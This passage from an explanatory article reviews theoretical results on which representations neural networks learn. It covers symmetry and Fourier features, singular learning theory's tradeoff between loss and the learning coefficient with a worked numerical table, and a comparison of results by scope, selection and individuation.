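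The proof assumes that a network has the symmetry and doesn't show that training produces it. In small experiments, Marchetti and colleagues trained networks to ignore an unknown group of transformations, then tried to work out from the weights how the transformations combine. They usually succeeded, even with quite noisy data. The theory doesn't yet cover the localised edge detectors common in vision networks, and it mainly concerns complex-valued weights, which few networks use.

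### Accuracy against simplicity

The preferred solution can also change with the amount of data. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes this for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow a path to one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability that depends on its prior probability and on how well it predicts the data. For n examples, a region of similar solutions has a score of approximately

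F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the region's lowest loss per example, and the learner favours the region with the lowest score.

The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the region's minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With n examples, the learner can detect differences in loss of about 1/n, so the region's probability is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives F. In an ordinary model where each of d weights matters independently, λ is d/2. In the network with weights a and b, only the product matters near a solution with ab = 1, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

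Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 10. The complex solution costs an extra 10 log n, and the simple one costs an extra 0.001n:

| Examples | Cost of the higher loss | Cost of the higher λ | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | Simple |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About equal |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122 | Complex |

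The switch between the two solutions is abrupt. At 112,000 examples the odds are about 70 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 122,000 they are about 130 to 1 against it. Smaller terms that the formula omits could move the switch by several thousand examples. If the two solutions used different concepts, learners in the same world could disagree only because one had seen more data. A selection theorem therefore has to state how much data it assumes, and two learners that match may stop matching as they keep learning.

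It is less clear how far this applies to gradient descent. A large region of good weights should be easier for any search to find, so SGD may also tend to find solutions with a low λ. But SGD follows a single path and doesn't sample the weights in proportion to their probability. In the two-weight network, every solution with ab = 1 has the same L and λ, so the formula can't explain why SGD drifts to equal weights. The length of training can matter too. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) reports experiments in which the frequencies that an image network came to measure depended on the number of training steps.

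### Which requirements the results meet

The results differ most on scope, selection and individuation:

| Result | Scope | Selection | Individuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | Many linear designs, but the same labels | Best solutions under an approximation to SGD | None, since concepts can mix |
| Linear autoencoder | One linear design | Gradient flow, if it reaches a best solution, or weight decay's best solutions | None |
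| Two contrastive objectives | Two objectives in a small artificial world | Best solutions as the data grow | None |
| Neurons aligned with the label | Two-layer networks with a linear label | Proved for SGD itself | Yes, but the label supplies the concept |
| Concept directions | Text made from yes-or-no concepts | Gradient descent on part of the task | Yes, for the assumed concepts |
| Fourier features | Certain networks with an exact symmetry | Not addressed | A fixed list of waves |
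| Loss and complexity | A very broad class of models | Proved for Bayesian learning | None |

Some of these results also help show whether a network uses the information it represents. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, if a network that predicts speed kept an unused copy of the temperature in its hidden layer, the copy would enlarge the next layer's gradients, so the preferred solution leaves it out. In the network that Tsikouras and colleagues studied, the neurons' sensitivity to temperature becomes negligible compared with their sensitivity to speed. The formula for Bayesian learning gives no comparable result, because it only scores solutions without describing their parts.

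In most of these models, translating one learner's representation into another's takes only a rotation and a change of scale, a linear map, or a projection onto one direction. For the two contrastive objectives, a known formula converts one learner's distances into the other's.

None of the theorems shows that learned representations match human concepts. Jiang and colleagues come closest, but they assume that concepts such as gender generate the text. Tsikouras and colleagues' proof would still hold if a network aligned its neurons with a label that means nothing to people.
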